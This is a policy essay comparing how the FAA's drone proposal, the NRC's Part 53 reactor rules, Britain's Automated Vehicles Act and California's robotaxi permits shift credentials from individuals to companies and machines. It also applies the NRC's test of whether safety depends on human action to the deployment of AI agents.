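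A drone under Part 108 would need neither a type certificate nor an airworthiness certificate. Its manufacturer would test the design against industry standards that the FAA had accepted, then declare that it complied. If satisfied, the FAA would grant an "airworthiness acceptance", which FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* describes as a substitute for traditional certification. The FAA would still be approving the machine, but it would rely much more on the manufacturer's declaration.

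The manufacturer would also write the operating instructions, which would specify how many drones one coordinator could supervise and whether the drone needed a coordinator. If the FAA accepted a design that needed no coordinator, the drone could fly with no human monitoring it.

The requirements include a flight test of 150 hours without a failure that leads to an unsafe condition. By the rule of three, passing would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures at 3/150, or one every 50 hours. A company whose 100 drones each flew four hours a day could have eight such failures daily without contradicting the test. Real drones should do far better, but the evidence for that has to come from the design standards, which require backup power and propulsion, and from the data that manufacturers would have to collect in service. An unsafe failure in a small drone is less likely to kill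 anyone than one in an airliner, because nobody is on board.

Drones flying out of sight must avoid each other as well as crewed aircraft. Under Part 146 of the same proposal, the FAA would certify "automated data service providers" to compare planned routes and resolve conflicts before takeoff (strategic deconfliction). Some might also track nearby aircraft and suggest maneuvers to avoid them. A drone company could become its own provider or hire one. Nilsson (2025) notes in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that a certified provider could rely on software vendors outside its direct control, as long as the service as a whole met the requirements. Air traffic controllers hold individual licenses, so here too the credential would move from a person to an organization and its software.

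### One delivery and its possible failures

Suppose a company uses 60 drones, each weighing less than 55 pounds, to deliver prescriptions from a pharmacy to houses in a suburb. If the suburb is not too densely populated, a permit is enough. The FAA must first approve the delivery area. The company submits the area's boundaries, the takeoff and landing sites, and the approximate number of daily flights. It must also show that it has adequate radio coverage and a procedure for lost connections. The Transportation Security Administration approves a limited security program, partly to keep explosives out of the packages.

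On the day of the flight, an employee loads the drone at a site closed to the public. The company checks for airspace restrictions and hazards along the route, and its data service provider checks for conflicts with other drones' planned flights. The drone then flies itself at or below 400 feet, giving way to any aircraft that broadcasts its position. A coordinator watches it and several other drones on a screen. The customer, who is the user here, needs no credential.

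If something goes wrong, the responsible party depends on whose duty covered the failure:

| What goes wrong | Who answers to the FAA | The duty involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A motor stops because of a design fault | Manufacturer | Meeting the declared standards and keeping the design safe in service |
| A motor stops because nobody maintained it | Drone company | Following the manufacturer's maintenance instructions |
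| The traffic service misses a conflict between two routes | Data service provider | Meeting the standards for its certified service |
| The drone loses its radio connection and strays | Drone company | Providing coverage and a lost-connection procedure |
| A coordinator overlooks a warning | Drone company, through its supervisor | Training staff and limiting how many drones each one watches |
| The drone collides with a crop duster that was not broadcasting its position | Possibly the crop duster's pilot | Giving way to the drone |

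Some failures would involve several of these duties. If a coordinator overlooks a warning while watching 20 drones, the company may say that the manufacturer's instructions allowed 20, and the manufacturer may say that it assumed better-trained coordinators. The approval of the 737 MAX involved a similar unchecked assumption about pilots. As a partial safeguard, the FAA plans to evaluate each proposal to fly multiple drones individually. The FAA's proposed rule would also forbid companies to give a coordinator more drones than that person could safely manage in an emergency. But the FAA would not examine the coordinators, so it would depend on the company's evidence about what they could manage.

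The coordinator who overlooked the warning would have no certificate for the FAA to suspend. Airlines must check a pilot's record before hiring, but a coordinator dismissed for carelessness might find work at another drone company that never learned why. The FAA could act against the first company's permit, which gives that company a strong reason to supervise its staff but does less to stop a careless coordinator from moving to another company.

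### The objections

The FAA had received 1,025,014 comments on the proposal by January 2026. Agencies normally respond to comments in the preamble to the final rule, so most of the FAA's answers so far are ones it gave in advance, in the proposal.

Coordinators' training could vary widely between permit holders, and five hours of experience is a low minimum for someone who may have to handle several drones in trouble at once. Duquette, in *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, draws on experience as a licensed airline dispatcher to call for greater accountability for anyone who makes operational decisions. Experts in Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* found the proposal's treatment of supervision inconsistent in places.

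The FAA answers that companies must train everyone involved and keep records, and that riskier operations need a training program the agency has accepted. This is reasonable for certificate holders but less convincing for permits, because a permit could cover as many as 100 delivery drones. The FAA could add a federal knowledge test for coordinators at little cost, since it already runs one for Part 107, and coordinators wouldn't have to learn to fly by hand.

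Small businesses have the opposite complaint, that the proposal requires too much. DroneXL doubted that the average drone user could manage the paperwork. A self-employed surveyor who now flies drones out of sight under a Part 107 waiver would need a permit, a compliant drone and security clearance, and would have to write a cybersecurity policy and report flight data to the FAA. The surveyor's existing certificate would not automatically count toward the required training.

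Part of this burden comes with any organization license. A remote pilot passes one test and can then work for anyone, while a company has to maintain policies, records and a supervisor whether it owns one drone or a hundred. The cost per drone therefore falls as the fleet grows, which favors large firms. The FAA's main concession is the permit, which has lighter requirements. Nilsson also reports that people who hold an operating certificate and perform every function themselves would be exempt from several of the rules on safety management systems. That relief makes sense, but the corporate model still works oddly in a one-person company, where the coordinator is also the employer who decides whether the coordinator is competent.

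Manufacturers' declarations raise a different problem, because staff would be declaring compliance for their own employer. DroneXL found it interesting that the FAA would shift more responsibility to industry so soon after the controversy over Boeing. Some of the Boeing employees who checked designs failed to pass on concerns, even though they were acting on the FAA's behalf. The FAA would have unrestricted access to a drone manufacturer's facilities and data, but this helps only if inspectors have the time and expertise to use it.

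Supporters consider the protections sufficient. Replying to critics in a comment to the FAA, Diana Furchtgott-Roth of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote that the proposal had "strong safety margins and notable redundancy". The case for declarations is strongest for light drones over thinly populated land, where a crash would probably damage little besides the drone, and weaker for the heaviest drones, at 1,320 pounds, and for any drone that might hit a crewed aircraft.

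Pilots' groups have focused on the risk of collisions. Drones now give way to all other aircraft, but under the proposal a crewed aircraft that did not broadcast its position would generally have to give way to a Part 108 drone. *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), lists the exceptions: flights to and from airports and heliports, the controlled airspace around busy airports, and densely populated areas. The National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA), which represents crop-dusting pilots, wrote in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft".

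Their objection bears on the FAA's argument that the pilot certificate can be dropped because technology has taken over the pilot's functions. Outside the excepted areas, the drone only has to detect aircraft that broadcast their position. The pilot of an aircraft that doesn't broadcast would have to see the drone and avoid it. Safety would still depend on a credited human action, but by a pilot who has no connection with the drone company and may be flying low over a field, looking out for power lines.

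The FAA has visibly reconsidered only this objection. In January 2026 it reopened the comment period to gather more views on the right-of-way rules and on the devices that aircraft could use to broadcast their position. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

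### Where the rule stands

In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress gave the FAA four months to propose a rule and 16 months after publishing the proposal to finish it. The proposal was due in September 2024, but the FAA published it on August 7, 2025, which made the final rule due by December 7, 2026. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs began reviewing the final version on July 10, 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the office still had the rule on December 3, four days before the deadline.

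The final rule may differ from the proposal. The FAA has made large changes to a drone rule before. After the public objected, it dropped a plan to make drones identify themselves over the internet. But when it reopened comments on the current proposal in January, it did not ask about pilot certificates, which slightly suggests that it still intends not to require them.

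## Nuclear reactors designed to be safe without operator action

Under the FAA's drone proposal, companies would judge their own coordinators' competence, even for flights where a coordinator might have to intervene. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, is stricter about relaxing personal license requirements for operators. The company must first prove that the plant would stay safe without its operators' help and despite their credible mistakes.

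The condition is in Part 53, a set of licensing rules for new commercial reactors that the NRC published on March 30, 2026. The rules took effect on April 29, according to *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Part 53 is optional, according to the official text in eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), so companies can still apply under the older rules, which the NRC wrote mainly for large water-cooled reactors.

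Operators at existing plants must hold a personal license from the NRC (eCFR). To renew it, they must be in good enough health, pass requalification exams and annual operating tests, and have a satisfactory record. These plants need their crews in an accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC added a technical adviser to each shift to help the crew recognize and diagnose problems. In its answers to public comments on Part 53, the NRC (2026) says it expects reactors licensed under the new rules to have very few, if any, operator actions that matter much to risk.

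### When safety relies on a person

The NRC requires every applicant under Part 53 to submit a function allocation, which assigns each safety function to people, automation, active safety features (such as pumps), passive ones (such as cooling by natural convection) or inherent characteristics of the design. The NRC uses the allocation to find credited human actions, which are those the safety argument depends on. It used to cover function allocation in guidance, but moved it into the rule because reviewers of unfamiliar designs could not otherwise tell what role the operators had.

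The Code of Federal Regulations (2026) calls a plant that needs no credited human action a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". Section 53.800(a) sets five criteria:

1. The plant meets its safety limits without credited human action. These include limits on radiation doses in design-basis accidents, the postulated accidents that engineers use to set requirements for safety equipment.
2. The risk assessment, in which engineers work through possible sequences of failures, also gives acceptable results without help from operators.
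3. The function allocation shows that no function required for safety relies on credited human action.
4. Credible human error cannot disable the safety features, whether an operator does the wrong thing or fails to act. Nor can a credible equipment failure leave somebody having to work them by hand.
5. The plant has adequate defense in depth without any important human action. Defense in depth means having at least two independent layers of protection, so that safety never rests on a single layer, however strong.

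Suppose the pump cooling a reactor stops. If an operator has to open a valve within 30 minutes to start the backup cooling, the analysis relies on that action and the plant does not qualify. It also does not qualify if the valve opens automatically but could credibly stick, leaving an operator to open it by hand. A design in which the coolant keeps circulating by natural convection might qualify, but not if an operator could block the flow by mistakenly closing a valve. The designer could add a lock to prevent this.

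A plant that fails the test can still operate, but as an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", which needs individually licensed operators and a staffing plan backed by studies of what they can do. A comparable rule in aviation would have treated the pilots' response to MCAS as a credited action and required Boeing to produce evidence that ordinary crews could respond in time.

When Hybrid Power Technologies complained that the staffing rules ignored the automated nature of future reactors, the NRC replied that the key question is whether the plant relies on the operator for safety. Even a highly automated plant fails this test if a person is the backup for the automation. A plant can pass with operators working the controls every day, as long as their mistakes cannot defeat its protections.

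### Two kinds of operator license

At a self-reliant plant, Part 53 itself grants a "general license" to anyone employed in a post that may involve working the reactor's controls. Operators do not apply for it, and the NRC does not send them a document. But employees who have not passed the company's examination are not qualified for the post, so the license does not cover them. The Code of Federal Regulations treats the two groups as follows:

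| | Individually licensed operators | Generally licensed operators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the license | The NRC issues it to a named applicant | The rule grants it to anyone qualified and employed in the post |
| Initial training | Company program that the NRC has approved | Company program that the NRC has approved |
| First examination | The NRC approves each exam in advance, then gives it or lets the company do so | The company prepares and gives the exam under an approved program, and the NRC may attend |
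| Repeat examinations | At least every 24 months | At an interval set in the approved program |
| Power to waive the first examination | NRC | Company, within its approved program |
| Medical examination | Before licensing and every two years | No requirement |
| Drug and alcohol rules | Yes | Yes |
| Expiry | After six years, or on leaving the job | On leaving the job |
| Names | The company reports departures and reassignments within 30 days | The company sends the NRC an annual list |
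| Sanctions | The NRC can suspend, modify or revoke the license | The NRC can suspend the license for one individual |

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, doubted that the new license would reduce the administrative burden by much. The NRC pointed out that the license doesn't require medical examinations, applications or renewals. When it proposed the rule, it had estimated savings of about $2 million per facility.

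The NRC could not abolish the operator's license. When Hybrid Power Technologies asked it to accept companies' own certifications of their operators, the NRC answered that the Atomic Energy Act requires it to set uniform conditions for licensing them. The general license satisfies the statute with much less paperwork. Each operator still holds a federal license, but most of the evidence for it now concerns the plant's design and the company's training program rather than the operator.

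### What the operators still have to do

The company's staffing plan must provide enough operators to monitor fueled reactors continually and ensure that somebody is always responsible for the plant. The operators do not always have to be in a control room. Some designers want to combine the operator's job with other work on the site, and the NRC noted that an operator out in the plant would not hear an alarm in the control room. The design must therefore give operators the reactor data they need wherever they are, and let them send out maintenance staff and carry out their part of the emergency plan.

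Operators must also be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from their location. The draft rule required this only at self-reliant plants. A commenter pointed out that operators at the other plants might also work off site, and that a designer might leave out the shutdown control if automatic features already dealt with the reactor's heat production. The NRC agreed and extended the requirement to both kinds of plant.

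The best reason to keep the shutdown control at a plant that has to be safe without it is that the safety analysis could be wrong. The NRC did not want to discourage operators from adding to defense in depth, and a shutdown control is an easy way for them to do so. But when the company argues that the plant qualifies, it cannot assume that anyone will use the control.

Operators must still use considerable judgment in deciding whether to approve a departure from the plant's license conditions in an emergency. The Code of Federal Regulations allows a company to depart from those conditions if the public needs immediate protection and nothing within them would obviously provide it. A licensed operator has to approve the departure, and at a self-reliant plant a generally licensed one can do so. That is a serious decision to leave to someone the NRC has not examined, although the need should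 be very rare if the plant meets the criteria. The company must also make an engineer available to advise the operators in situations their procedures and training do not cover.

The NRC can suspend an operator for breaking its rules, for conduct that endangers the plant, or for drug and alcohol violations. The FAA would have no such power over drone coordinators. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to remove the annual list of names or make it less burdensome, but the NRC kept it because it needs to know who holds the license.

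The company also has a continuing duty to keep the design within the five criteria. The institute considered this redundant because companies already check whether each change to a plant needs a license amendment. The NRC disagreed because the duty concerns whether the whole design still qualifies, not just each change separately.

### Objections to the criteria

The NRC received 152 submissions on the proposed rule, and some of the most substantial criticism of the operator provisions came from the industry. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted a time limit, so that a plant could qualify if it needed no human help for the first 72 hours or seven days. It argued that few plants would otherwise meet the defense-in-depth criterion. The NRC refused because a fixed period would suit some designs and not others. Instead, a plant has to reach a defined end state with no credited human action, and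 the test does not cover anything people do afterwards. I think this is the better rule if the end state is stable, because a reactor that becomes dangerous on the eighth day still depends on its operators.

The NRC relaxed the criterion on defense in depth. Its draft seemed to require every layer of protection to work without people, which one commenter called "excessive and likely impractical to achieve". The final version rules out only "important" human actions, so operators can contribute to a layer without disqualifying the plant. Reviewers will have to judge which actions are important.

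A commenter from New York State opposed the general license and wanted these operators to have medical evaluations like those of other reactor operators. The NRC answered that the operators have no expected role in fulfilling safety functions, so less oversight is justified. This is a good answer if the plant meets the criteria, because an operator who collapsed at the controls would not endanger the public. But if the safety analysis were wrong, the plant might need its operators to act, and the NRC would have checked them less than other reactor operators.

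Romney Duffey, another commenter, observed that risk assessments have limited capabilities and incomplete scenarios, and asked how the NRC would determine how much diversity and redundancy was enough. The NRC replied that designs differ too much for a general answer and that it would judge each application separately. Under that procedure, a risk assessment may still omit important scenarios. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS gave reassuring results but also left out scenarios.

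Others thought the NRC still required too much. One commenter objected to the simulator standards for training people who perform no safety function. The NRC kept those standards. It also still requires its approval of the training programs, which it considers necessary for uniform licensing conditions.

### Whether any plant has qualified

Probably no plant has qualified as self-reliant yet. The NRC decides this only when it approves an operating license, or a combined license to build and operate, under Part 53, so design approval alone is not enough. Part 53 had been in force for only about seven months by early December 2026, and a 2025 executive order gives the NRC up to 18 months to decide on a new reactor.

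The NRC may relax its requirements further for microreactors, whose output ranges from a few kilowatts to tens of megawatts. In May 2026 it proposed a separate set of rules, Part 57, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (NRC, 2026). According to an NRC summary, companies could include features for off-site or autonomous operation. Power Magazine reported that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. The executive order set a deadline of November 23 for the final rule. The rule was not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under that order.

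### Applying the test to AI

The function allocation would transfer easily to AI. A company that deploys an AI agent often has an employee review the agent's work, and the company should have to state whether safety depends on that review. If it does, the company needs to provide evidence about the reviewer's skill, workload and available time. If the company claims that the agent is safe without review, it cannot also list the reviewer as a safeguard.

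It would be much harder to prove that an AI system qualifies. Many microreactors rely on gravity and natural convection, as Power Magazine notes, and engineers can calculate and test these effects before a plant opens. Under the rule Hale described, applicants can also use test data from demonstration reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorized, though the NRC still reviews the commercial plant. A learned model, by contrast, has no known property that reliably makes it safer as conditions get worse, and its developer can't list in advance all the inputs that would lead it to do something harmful.

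The NRC was cautious even about ordinary software. Tom Gurdziel, a commenter, suggested adding "digital software/controls" to the ways a plant could protect itself against human error. The NRC declined, because the criterion is meant to ensure "highly robust mechanisms". But elsewhere in the same document, it accepted that an applicant might meet the criteria through automation. An applicant can therefore rely partly on software, but has to show that it is robust enough.

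For AI, the most promising approach is probably to put engineered protections around the model. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices from an account that holds $10,000 and has no overdraft. The company can lose at most $10,000, however badly the model behaves. A limit of $2,000 a day would be weaker, because the total loss would depend on how soon somebody noticed, which would then be a credited human action. Reactor licenses similarly limit the amount of radioactive material in the plant.

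The criterion on human error applies here too. If an employee could turn on automatic top-ups by ticking the wrong box, or give the agent the password to a larger account, a credible mistake would remove the protection. The company would have to prevent such changes, not just tell its staff to avoid them.

An agent that gives medical advice or writes software for other companies can do harm through the content of its answers, and a limit on its spending or permissions would neither prevent nor cap that harm. A second model could check the answers, but it would be a less independent layer of defense than it appeared, since language models tend to make the same mistakes. For these uses the company would have to rely on evidence about the model's behavior, including tests of the agent, or on a competent human reviewer.

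A shutdown control is also not enough to make an AI agent safe. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so the NRC insists on a defined end state. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database might leave both copies unusable. Its developer would have to define a safe end state and show that the agent, or the software around it, could reach that state without human help. If the agent hands the task to a person when something goes wrong, its safety depends on that person.

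Part 53 also contains a possible template for users without credentials. A reactor may automatically follow outside instructions to raise or lower its output, provided that a licensed operator, an automated control system or a cautiously set protection system can immediately reject unsafe demands. The sender needs no operator's license because the plant does not have to follow the instructions. An AI agent could accept instructions from an untrained user on the same terms, but only if the mechanism for rejecting unsafe ones is reliable. A fixed limit in conventional software could meet that condition more easily than the AI model's own judgment, and it would still apply after the developer replaced the model.

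## Self-driving cars in Great Britain and California

The NRC sorts reactors by whether their safety depends on a person. Great Britain plans to sort self-driving cars similarly, by whether someone sits ready to take over. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still requires that person to have a driver's license, but not a passenger in a car that never needs anyone to take over. In both cases, a company is responsible for how the car drives. California also puts most of the responsibility on companies, through permits, and has had several years of robotaxi failures to learn from.

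### What Britain approves

In Great Britain, a self-driving car first needs type approval, like any other new model. An authority checks that it meets technical standards, including those for safety and environmental performance. The car then needs a second approval of the machine, called authorization, from the Secretary of State for Transport.

To be authorized, the car must pass the Act's self-driving test. It must be designed or adapted to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the car and that nobody is watching the car or the road in order to intervene immediately. A system that needs its driver to keep watching the road therefore fails the test. From January 7, 2027, companies will not be allowed to use "self-driving" or "driverless" to market cars with these systems, according to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving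 Regime* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

The authorization specifies the locations and circumstances in which each self-driving feature may operate, and classifies the feature as "user-in-charge" or "no-user-in-charge".

Each authorized car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which would normally be the carmaker or the software developer. This company has general responsibility for making sure the car still passes the self-driving test, including after software updates. It must be of good repute, in good financial standing and competent to do the job, so Britain licenses the organization as well as the machine.

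For trips with no user-in-charge, Parliament added another license for organizations. The license holder, which the Act calls an "operator", must detect and deal with problems during the journey. One company could presumably fill both roles.

### A motorway trip with a user-in-charge

Suppose a woman owns a car authorized to drive itself on motorways in dry weather. She drives to the motorway and switches the feature on. She becomes the user-in-charge, because she is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it. She can stop watching the road. If the car speeds or cuts somebody off, she has committed no offense, and the government can take action against the self-driving entity.

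For most other purposes the Act still treats her as the driver. Her immunity covers how the car drives but not "the condition or qualifications of the driver", so she must be sober and have a driver's license. She must also pay tolls, and she commits an offense if she switches the feature on when a careful user would have seen that the car was in a dangerous state.

Then it starts to rain, and the car issues a transition demand, which tells her to take control within a set period.

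| Stage | What the car must do | Who answers for bad driving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the demand | Drive safely and legally | The self-driving entity |
| During the transition period | Keep driving safely and legally while she prepares | The self-driving entity, until she takes control |
| After she takes control | Work as an ordinary car | She does, but not for the results of something the car did earlier, if she has since driven as a careful and competent driver would |
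| After the period ends and she has not responded | Alert her again and deal safely with the situation | She can be liable, unless the offense results from the car's failure to deal safely with her not responding |

In the last case, the self-driving entity may face sanctions too, because the feature is still engaged. If the woman is prosecuted, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. She will probably need the car's data, which the company will probably hold. People injured in a crash don't have to wait for a decision on who was at fault. Under a separate law from 2018, the car's insurer pays them first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

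By the NRC's test, the user's response would not be a credited human action if the car really could cope without her. Parliament told ministers to write rules that achieve this "so far as" they consider "reasonably practicable", a weaker condition than the NRC's. Coping might also mean stopping in a live motorway lane, which is safer than driving on blind but still dangerous. A manufacturer whose car can only stop in its lane is relying on most users to respond in time, and ought to have evidence that they will.

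### How quickly people take back control

Researchers have mostly used driving simulators to study how quickly people take back control from an automated car. In Eriksson and Stanton's 2017 experiment, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 26 people rode at motorway speed and took over when asked, with no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds when they were reading. The slowest took more than 25 seconds.

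Drivers with less warning take back control from the car faster, but not necessarily well. In a 2013 simulator study, *"Take Over!"*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers who were busy with a tablet either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those given five seconds decided sooner but generally responded worse. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in 2019 and also found shorter takeover times in urgent situations. Drivers took longer if they had been holding a device such as a phone, and less time if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

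Drivers can take the wheel before they have regained full control of the car. Merat, Jamson and colleagues found in *Transition to Manual* (2014) that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering after the automation handed over. The British Act makes a driver fully responsible from the moment they take control, though it protects them from the results of what the car did beforehand.

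Real drivers would probably do worse than these results suggest, because volunteers in a simulator know that something is going to happen and few of them have spent two hours watching films first. But fear of dying, which is absent in a simulator, might improve real drivers' responses. The spread of response times matters more than the average. An existing UN regulation on automated lane keeping normally gives drivers at least ten seconds to take over before the car starts an emergency stop. That would be enough for most of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers but not for the slowest. Boeing's assumption that professional pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds failed in the same way.

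A driver's license is also weak evidence that someone can take over from a self-driving car. Passing a driving test shows that they could once drive continuously for less than an hour, not that they can put down a book and take over in heavy rain, perhaps after months in which the car did most of the driving. Britain could require some training in takeovers, as airlines do, but the Act itself doesn't require it.

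### A taxi ride without one

On the way home from a pub, the same woman takes a taxi that has no user-in-charge. She needs no license, and it doesn't matter how much she has drunk. If the taxi runs a red light, the self-driving entity is responsible. If the taxi breaks down across a junction and nobody notices, the licensed company overseeing the journey is at fault. The government cannot fine the self-driving entity for a traffic violation caused wholly by that company's failure.

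Parliament made it a crime to use a car with nobody in a position to control it unless an authorized feature is engaged and a licensed company is overseeing the trip. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone. The Act does not itself require the company's remote staff to be individually licensed, but ministers could add requirements for them in the licensing regulations.

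Most of this system is not yet in operation. The part that came into force on May 15, 2026 lets the government issue permits for automated taxi and bus services, and applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later, Simmons & Simmons report. Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, but under the old rules for private hire cars, which require a licensed driver to sit at the wheel and remain legally responsible even while the software drives. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no company had completed even the first stage of the new permit process in London.

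These drivers are in a worse legal position than the woman on the motorway, who can read a book while her car drives itself and is not responsible for its mistakes. They have to watch software drive all day and are responsible for the mistakes it makes.

### "Careful and competent"

Parliament set two safety aims for self-driving cars. Authorized vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them. The government must turn these aims into a statement of safety principles, and no minister can authorize a car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

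The British government published a draft for consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), in June and took comments until September 9. It proposes to require self-driving cars to be only as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is meant to be higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In an earlier consultation, 56 percent of respondents supported the standard and 39 percent opposed it. Some thought it too low for machines that never get tired. Industry respondents replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or knew how to measure one.

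Most of the ten draft principles describe behavior, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding safely to emergency services. The first requires cars to obey traffic law, including temporary restrictions at roadworks. Another forbids any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users, so fewer passenger deaths could not offset many more cyclist deaths.

The British government rejected a numerical safety target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It argued that trials in Britain will be too small to produce statistically significant results for some time, that accident records vary in quality, and that collisions can only be counted after the cars are on the road. These are good reasons not to require a number before launch, but they are less persuasive once fleets have driven hundreds of millions of miles, especially since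 ministers must publish an annual report on the cars' performance anyway.

Because the draft sets no numerical standard, it depends heavily on the government's view that if a vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, self-driving cars collectively will be as safe as those drivers. This would follow if examiners could observe all the behavior that matters, but software can drive faultlessly for weeks and then do something no sober person would do, and every copy may do it. The draft also leaves out the handover to a user-in-charge, which the government plans to cover in other rules.

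A new UN regulation on automated driving systems would help fill the gap. It applies at type approval and uses nearly the same standard, a "competent and careful human driver", but it also requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system, to show that its simulations and track tests are credible, and to monitor its cars in service. The manufacturer must submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is free from unreasonable risk, with evidence for each claim. *Automated vehicles* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the regulation to come into force, if adopted. The government argued against a stricter British standard partly on the grounds that it would add to these international requirements and delay deployment.

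### Permits for companies in California

The United States has no equivalent of British type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a model before it goes on sale, though it can investigate defects and order recalls. The states license drivers. Driving software is equipment that does a driver's job, so it did not fit either system, and California responded by requiring the companies that make it to get permits.

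California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, meaning service to the public. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, 36 companies had permits to test with a safety driver and six had received permits to test without one. Companies could previously choose where to start, but rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require them to go through the stages in order, drive 50,000 test miles at each one (500,000 for heavy trucks), and prepare a safety case.

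Fifty thousand miles is a modest requirement. By the rule of three, driving that far without a crash would only show that the car crashes less often than about once every 17,000 miles. At that rate, a typical American motorist would have nearly one crash a year. Driving that far can expose bad software, but evidence that the software is safe has to come from the safety case and later experience.

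California still requires individual credentials from some people, though not from passengers. Safety drivers, for example, need three years' driving experience, a nearly clean record and no drunk-driving offense in the past ten years. The 2026 rules add license and training requirements for remote staff, both those who can drive a car from a distance and those who only assist it.

The new rules also changed what companies report. Instead of "disengagements", when a test driver or the system switched the software off, companies now report system failures, miles traveled and every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. The California State Assembly notes that the DMV had previously learned about stuck cars from social media and the news. During testing, companies must also report hard braking on faster roads. Rear-end collisions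 made up 58 percent of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, and a car that brakes unnecessarily can cause one.

### What Cruise did not tell the regulators

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, just after a state commission had allowed it to expand, its cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire truck. The DMV could formally sanction Cruise only by suspending or revoking its permit. It instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

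On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but a human driver would have known a person was under the car.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and showed them video of the crash. The California State Assembly describes claims that the staff paused the video before it showed the dragging, but Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. The DMV suspended the company's permits for driverless testing and deployment on October 24, partly because it judged that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

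The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to let the video show what happened, but a bad internet connection had interfered with playing it. Staff had not mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it by then. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, because its written report to NHTSA had left out the dragging. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business soon afterwards, and Cruise never got its driverless permits back.

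The dragging was a software fault that Cruise could fix with an update. Cruise's silence about the dragging did more damage to its permit, because the DMV cannot watch a whole fleet and has to rely on the company's reports. The FAA had the same problem with Boeing, which did not disclose its test pilot's ten-second response.

Britain has made withholding safety information in this way a serious crime. Under the Act, a company that gives the government false safety information or fails to provide required information can be fined, and an individual can go to prison for up to five years. The person the company nominated to be responsible for the information can also be guilty, as can a senior manager who went along with the offense. The maximum sentence rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of accident and such an accident then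 kills or seriously injures someone. Cruise's conduct after October 2 would not have met that condition, because the pedestrian was already hurt, but it might have if one of its cars had later dragged someone else.

### How police cite a car with no driver

California traffic tickets go to drivers, so police officers who stopped an empty car had no clear way to cite it. Since July 1, 2026, they have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains the procedure. The officer can tell the manufacturer's remote staff that a notice is coming, and then either leaves it in the car with the registration and insurance papers or gives it to an employee who comes to the scene. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has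 marked the driving as a danger to others. The DMV may ask for video and for data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

The notice is not a fine. Critics quoted by Land Line, a trucking magazine, pointed out that the law behind it did not say what would happen to a company that received one or failed to pass it on. Under rules the DMV has since made, a company that misses the deadline for passing on a notice can have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked. Phil Ting, the legislator who wrote the law, expected the DMV to respond to the violations themselves by adjusting permits as notices accumulated. This makes some sense, because a fine of a few hundred dollars would not matter to Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, while a permit restriction applies to every car with the same fault. But it works only if the DMV notices the pattern and acts on it.

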